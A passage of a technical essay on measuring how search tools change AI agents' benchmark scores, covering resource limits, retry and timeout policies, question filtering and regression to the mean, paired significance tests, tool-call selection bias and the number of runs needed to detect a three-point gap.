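|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the resources removed almost two thirds of the errors but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. This is another reason to doubt scores that exclude crashed runs. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4, so at least 2 points of the gain must have come from runs that wouldn't have crashed. The extra memory let the agent try approaches it couldn't use before, such as installing large software packages.

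Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism unless the set-ups match. That figure comes from coding tasks that need a lot of memory. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Question answering with search needs little memory, and its scores probably depend more on rate limits, slow pages and the search provider, so setting a threshold for it would require separate experiments. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic, but didn't measure the effect. Interleaving the tool-enabled and no-tool runs would keep such changes from affecting only one setting.

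### Retry policies

Written policies don't count a crash against the agent, but they differ on timeouts. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests question answering over personal files such as emails and photos. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) covers making programs run faster, and *EverydayBench* (2026) covers everyday digital work.

| Policy | After a crash or provider error | After a timeout |
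|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rerun | Rerun |
| Lin and colleagues | Retry a limited number of times, then leave unscored | Count as a failure if the agent used up the budget |
| *Accelerate Bench* | Continue the run or replace it with a new one | Count as a failure |
| *EverydayBench* | Rerun until a run finishes | Rerun until a run finishes |

*HippoCamp*'s policy also allows a rerun when the answer is empty or unreadable, but never because it is wrong. This prevents the worst abuse, but some reruns still give the agent a second chance after its own mistakes. If an agent fails to finish 20% of its attempts and gets 60% of the finished ones right, it scores 48% with one attempt per question. With up to two reruns, it finishes 99.2% of the time and scores 59.5%. No-tool runs seldom trigger a rerun, so the policy raises tool-enabled scores most. *EverydayBench*'s policy goes further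 and measures how good the work is when the agent finishes, so readers can learn little from the score about how often it finishes.

*Accelerate Bench* reports most clearly which runs were counted. For eight agents, a table lists 768 scored runs alongside the unscored ones, which include 215 that ended in provider failures, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled and 65 valid runs that weren't among the three most recent for their agent and task. Only completion time and run status determined which runs counted, so nobody could pick the runs with better scores. Running out of memory counts as the agent's failure, which is fair only if the memory limit is high enough for the tasks.

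Lin and colleagues report coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score. It was 100% in their main evaluation and 90% in the experiment with supplied and retrieved records. In the latter, 184 of the 194 unscored runs came from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash. Lin and colleagues left out that model's accuracy instead of estimating it from the few complete cases.

An evaluator can also let an unfinished run continue. In *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), whose tests include BrowseComp, a run that hits its limit resumes from its existing context up to five times. The paper explains that discarding these runs would bias the results toward easier questions. The same policy applies to every method tested, but if each resumption gets a fresh budget, the real limit is up to six times the stated one.

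Scoring every invalid run as zero can be adequate when such runs are rare and spread evenly across conditions. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), an evaluation of medical agents, had 240 invalid runs (2.2%), split 63, 55, 58 and 64 across its four conditions. An even split is much less likely when one condition has tools and another doesn't.

The right policy also depends on what the evaluator is testing. When Epoch AI compared companies that serve the same models, it allowed three retries and then scored any remaining errors as failures, because it was testing reliability too. For its public benchmark scores, which are meant to measure the models, it normally retries until no errors remain.

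### Turn and token limits

The same limit can still give some models more room than others. If one model can send five searches in a turn and another only one, a 30-turn limit allows the first 150 searches and the second 30. A token limit may or may not include hidden reasoning, and results under a time limit depend partly on how fast the provider's servers are.

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed coding runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% across harnesses. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The standard limit had made a slow harness look incapable, and a slow search tool could have the same effect on results in the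 tool-enabled setting.

An evaluator can test whether a limit matters by doubling it on a sample of questions. If the score doesn't change, the limit is generous enough for measuring what the agent can do. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this kind of calibration and gave every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and responses that exceeded the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit both the time and output limits, but it was run without a setting that allows longer outputs, so its score may understate what it can do. Terminal-Bench also requires new runs whenever a limit changes, because scores under the old limit are no longer comparable.

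A tight limit is appropriate when a product has the same limit or when the comparison is about results under equal budgets. In either case, the harness should reserve enough tokens for a final answer. Forcing an answer at the limit makes unfinished runs scorable, but some of those answers will be guesses or recalled from training data. The log should mark forced answers so that readers can see how many there were and how many were right.

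### What to publish

A short table for each comparison would let readers apply their own rule. This one continues the invented example and adds an oracle setting.

| | No-tool | Oracle | Tool-enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Graded answers | 500 | 492 | 460 |
| Exhausted budget or context | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Crashed after all retries | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Right answers | 150 | 430 | 299 |
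| Score, with exhausted budgets wrong | 30.0% | 86.0% | 59.8% to 62.2% |

These counts imply that having to search lowers the score by 23.8 to 26.2 points. Dropping every unfinished run would give 87.4% for the oracle setting and 65.0% with tools, a difference of only 22.4 points.

The evaluator should also publish the limits, the errors that trigger a retry, the number of retries used in each setting, and the number of tool-enabled runs in which no search succeeded. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the grader actually scored, which would have exposed the airline error immediately. Masters and colleagues propose releasing the full trajectories with the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out. Anyone who disagrees with how timeouts were counted can then compute a new score without paying for the runs again.

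## Which questions are kept and how much scores vary between runs

Benchmark builders often run a model in one setting and discard some questions based on the result. This filtering can shift the oracle, no-tool and tool-enabled scores by different amounts. Scores also vary between runs, so an evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Filters that favour one setting

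| Benchmark | Questions before and after | What a question had to pass | Setting favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1,266 to 830 | A search model or an annotator found enough evidence for the known answer | Oracle, and to a lesser extent tool-enabled |
| MPW-Bench | 2,000 to 1,608 | A model reached the reference answer from the full list of facts | Oracle |
| TIDE-Bench, HotpotQA part | 7,405 to 500 | A small model did badly with no tools | Tool-enabled |

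BrowseComp-Plus dropped questions at three stages. OpenAI's o3, given each question and its answer, returned no usable evidence for 124 questions because of formatting errors or low confidence. Chen, Ma and colleagues removed another 137 because they couldn't download every page o3 had cited, and some of those addresses didn't exist. Annotators then rejected 175 more, mostly because the pages didn't support every clue and at least 20 minutes of further searching didn't turn up the missing evidence.

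The answers to the remaining questions are probably easier to find by searching than the answers to the discarded ones. This helps search agents only to a limited extent, because o3 could search for the answer by name and an agent under test can't. The filter helps in the oracle setting more directly, because annotators had confirmed that a person could answer each question from the documents. The filter is reasonable because an oracle run needs such documents, but the results don't cover the full set of 1,266 original questions.

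Chen, Shen and colleagues dropped 392 questions from MPW-Bench, some because their facts were faulty and others because Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer them from the facts. They don't say how many were in each group, so the effect on the oracle score is uncertain. If MindWatcher would have failed all 392 in both settings, its oracle score over the original 2,000 questions would be 68.3% instead of 85.0%, its unguided search score 31.0% instead of 38.6%, and the gap 37 points instead of 46. The real effect is probably smaller, and scores on questions with wrong reference answers wouldn't be meaningful.

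For TIDE-Bench, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B without tools and kept the 500 lowest-scoring questions from each large dataset. This selection leaves more room for tools to improve scores, especially for Qwen3-4B and models with similar knowledge. The effect is smaller for GPT-5, which knows many answers that Qwen3-4B doesn't. The choice of screening model may partly explain why tools helped Qwen3-4B but hurt GPT-5 on HotpotQA.

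### Screening once and running again

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly without tools. In a screening run it answers about 300 correctly, and the evaluator keeps only the 700 or so it missed, so its screening score on those is 0%. A second run on the same questions scores about 30%, because the model missed them by chance and they are no harder than the rest.

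Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the model also scores 30% with tools, comparing that score with the screening run would make a useless tool appear to raise the score by 30 points.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a filter also picks out some that are truly hard. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer on a question, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\text{Var}(p)$ across questions. The expected score when the model reruns the questions it failed once is

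$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\mu}.$$

If every question has a 30% chance of being answered correctly, the variance across questions is zero and the rerun scores 30%. If half the questions have a 60% chance and the other half have no chance, the variance is 0.09 and the rerun scores 17%. The score stays at 0% only if the model always answers each question the same way.

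In TIDE-Bench, for example, Qwen3-4B's F1 on HotpotQA was 0.44 over all 7,405 questions and 0 on the 500 that Li and colleagues kept. F1 on those 500 rose to 0.17 when they ran them again for their main no-tool results. Before the second run, they had also raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 0.2 and lowered the output limit. These changes probably don't explain the rise, because F1 on SimpleQA, which they didn't filter, stayed at 0.08.

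The maths results can't serve as evidence in the same way. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 55% to 90% on the filtered GSM8K questions, but it also rose from 49% to 94% on MATH, which was not filtered. Something other than question selection must have changed, perhaps the scoring.

A filter can also select questions that the scoring rule handles badly. Li and colleagues kept only SQuAD v2 questions with an F1 of zero in the screening run, yet a judge model marked 70% of Qwen3-4B's no-tool answers to these questions correct in the main run. The filter seems to have kept many questions on which F1 scores correct answers as wrong, perhaps because there are many ways to say that a question has no answer.

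Evaluators who screen questions should discard the screening run and make fresh runs in every setting, as Li and colleagues did. This removes the regression effect, but the measured gain from tools still applies to the selected questions, which may favour tools more than the original set does.

### Comparing answers question by question

When both settings use the same questions, an evaluator can compare the two answers to each one. The standard method for right-or-wrong scores is McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models altered to run more efficiently, and it works the same way for comparing settings. Here are invented results for 500 questions.

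| | Wrong with tools | Right with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without tools | 140 | 60 |
| Right without tools | 40 | 260 |

The model scores 60% without tools and 64% with them. On 400 questions the outcome is the same in both settings, so those questions don't help to decide which setting is better. If tools made no difference overall, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the test statistic is

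$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0.$$

This statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time, so the result just passes the usual significance threshold. An exact calculation with 100 coin tosses gives a probability of 5.7%, which just misses it. The evidence that tools helped is weak by either calculation.

With 30 gains and 10 losses, the difference in scores would still be 4 points, but the statistic would be 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Two reports with the same pair of scores can therefore provide very different evidence, which is a good reason to publish the gains and losses too.

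If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) would be 3.1 points. With pairing, it is 2.0 points for the 60–40 split and 1.3 for the 30–10 split. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two versions of a model that disagree on about 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2. Pairing helps less when comparing the oracle and no-tool settings, because evidence changes many more answers.

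The test also shows when a sample is too small. In GroundEval, DeepSeek V4 Pro got about five fewer of 39 questions right with tools. Even if it lost five questions and gained none, the exact probability would be $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6%.

Because questions with the same outcome in both settings don't affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to change. This saves money when the aim is to detect a difference, but it inflates the difference. Removing all 400 of these questions in the example would turn a 4-point gain into a 20-point one.

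### Gains and losses when nothing has changed

Zhang shows why the 40 losses can't be read as questions on which tools harm the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in both settings. If the two runs are independent, there is a 25% chance that the no-tool run is right and the tool-enabled run is wrong. That chance is 0% if shared randomness makes the runs always agree, and 50% if they always disagree. The true effect of tools and the expected difference between gains and losses are zero in all three cases.

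For independent runs, the expected share of losses is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu_0(x)\,(1-\mu_1(x))\right],$$

where $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ are the chances of a right answer to question $x$ without and with tools. This can be well above zero when the two chances are equal on every question. The image agent DeepEyesV2, for example, had gains and losses of about 9% each in Guo and colleagues' tests. A tool with no effect would produce almost the same figures if the agent had a 50% chance on 37% of the questions and always gave the same result on the rest.

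Repeating each question a few times doesn't solve this. Zhang considers three runs per setting on questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with or without tools. The tool-enabled runs would have fewer successes than the no-tool runs on 34% of questions, even though tools harm none of them. Adding questions would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards zero. Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for each question, then reporting both the share of questions where performance got worse with high confidence and the share where it possibly did.

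Evaluators can also run one setting twice to measure how many results change by chance. *The Replay Gap* (2026) does something similar with coding agents, branching a run partway through and continuing with either the same model or a different one. None of the 359 same-model branches changed the outcome, while switching models changed it five times. However, runs can differ even when the outcome stays the same. With one small model, 90% to 96% of the same-model branches took a different path, even at temperature 0.

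### Comparing only the runs that used a tool

An evaluator may want to look only at runs that called a tool, since an unused tool can't return anything useful. But the agent decides when to call one, so its decisions would determine which runs are kept.

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) studied agents that could search a small library of written coding advice. On 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on tasks where it retrieved advice than on tasks where it didn't. But on the tasks where it retrieved advice, it scored 9.1 points lower than it did on the same tasks without the library. The apparent benefit came from comparing different tasks, and Cho and Park conclude that models often retrieve advice on easier ones. The difference between tasks with and without retrieval varied widely across samples, at +46.2 points in another sample and −11.5 in a third, but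 the same-task difference was negative in all three.

Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in task difficulty, but Zhang shows that a bias can remain. If a fair coin toss determines whether each run succeeds, with or without a tool, an agent might call the tool exactly when its toss has come up heads and the run will succeed. An evaluator who keeps only the runs with a call then finds a success rate of 100%, while the matching no-tool runs, which have separate tosses, succeed 50% of the time. The tool appears to add 50 percentage points even though it has no effect.

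If the agent called the tool only when its run was going to fail, the same useless tool would appear to lower the score by 50 points. Bias in this direction may be common in practice, because an agent has more reason to search when it has made a mistake or is working through a confusing question.

The bias would disappear if both runs shared the same randomness. Cho and Park gave each pair of runs the same random seed, the number that starts the random sampling, but the prompts differed, and Zhang points out that nobody knows how closely the shared seed linked the outcomes.

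One solution is to select the questions using separate runs. The evaluator runs the agent several times to find the questions on which it usually calls a tool, then makes fresh runs on those questions in both settings. In the coin example, the agent calls the tool half the time on every question, and fresh runs would show no effect. A simpler option is to report the total effect on all questions and the share of runs that called a tool.

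The bias matters most when an agent calls tools selectively. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it could have affected the results for Thyme, which rarely called a tool, but it could hardly have affected those for DeepEyesV2, which nearly always called one.

### Variation between identical runs

The largest study of run-to-run variation used coding tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trajectories in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in one harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

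The range of scores grows as an evaluator adds runs, so the standard deviation, which was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, better indicates how far a single score may be off. An improvement of two or three points reported from one run of each system could therefore be due to chance.

Runs still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make them identical. Rounding differs slightly with the hardware and with which requests a server processes together, and one different token changes everything that follows. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Because runs can split this early, a shared seed is unlikely to make chance affect two runs in the same way when their prompts differ.

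Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the evaluator is measuring, which is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

Question answering with search seems to vary by a similar amount. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a multi-document benchmark, 64 times each. GPT-4o scored 38.2% without search and 63.5% with it. Their figures split the variance of a single answer into about 0.17 from differences between questions, in both settings, and 0.07 without search or 0.06 with it from differences between runs of the same question. On a 500-question test, the second part alone would give a standard deviation of about

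$$\sqrt{0.07/500} = 1.2 \text{ points.}$$

Most of this variation comes from questions near the limit of what a model can do. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent run five times got the same result every time on 16 of 32 test cases and mixed results on the other 16.

### What a three-point gap requires

How many questions and repeats does an evaluator need to detect a true 3-point difference between two settings? Miller gives a formula. For each question, take the difference between the model's expected scores in the two settings, and let $\omega^2$ be the variance of that difference across questions. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the run-to-run variances in the two settings. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs per question in each setting, the standard error of the average difference is

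$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}.$$

For significance at the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta = 2.80 \times \text{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\left(\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

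The FRAMES results give run-to-run variances of 0.07 and 0.06, and a variance between questions of 0.17 in each setting. The calculation also needs the correlation $\rho$ between the settings, which the results don't include. This correlation is high if the same questions are easy in both settings, and $\omega^2 = 0.34(1-\rho)$. The table shows the approximate requirements for $\delta = 0.03$ and two assumed correlations.

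| Runs per question in each setting | Questions if $\rho = 0.5$ | Total runs | Questions if $\rho = 0.8$ | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,620 | 5,240 | 1,730 | 3,460 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 8,200 | 1,160 | 4,640 |
| 4 | 1,770 | 14,160 | 880 | 7,040 |
| 8 | 1,620 | 25,920 | 730 | 11,680 |

New questions are a better use of runs than repeats, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude. Repeats help when no more questions are available, but their benefit is limited. With a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a 3-point gap takes at least about 1,480 questions, however many times each is run. BrowseComp-Plus has only 830, which is too few if its variances are similar. With a correlation of 0.8, those 830 would be enough with five runs per question in each setting.

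These figures are for a claim about questions of the same kind in general. If the claim is only about the questions on the test, $\omega^2$ drops out and the evaluator needs about 1,130 runs per setting, which means running each BrowseComp-Plus question twice. Bjarnason and colleagues make this narrower type of calculation. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point gap requires four runs of each system on the same 500 tasks.

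In an example with no run-to-run variation, Miller calculates that a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, but the correct number is 727. Miller assumes that expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, which makes $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the calculation.

The correlation has a large effect, and evidence from comparisons of models may not apply to comparisons of settings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that run-to-run variation was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. In that case, averaging over repeated runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, it cut the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But search can make some questions easy and leave others just as hard, so one model's scores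 in two settings may be less correlated than the scores of two similar models. A pilot with a few runs of 100 or so questions in each setting would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

Counting every repeat as a new question is a common shortcut that makes a comparison look more precise than it is. GPT-4o's 3,200 no-search answers on FRAMES come from only 50 questions. Treating them as 3,200 separate questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points, whereas the confidence interval that Mustahsan and colleagues report implies one of 6.0 points.

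Related questions cause a similar problem. MPW-Bench has four questions for each pair of players, companies or other entities, and a model that misunderstands one may misunderstand the others. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, detecting the same gap takes four times as many questions as the reported one implies.
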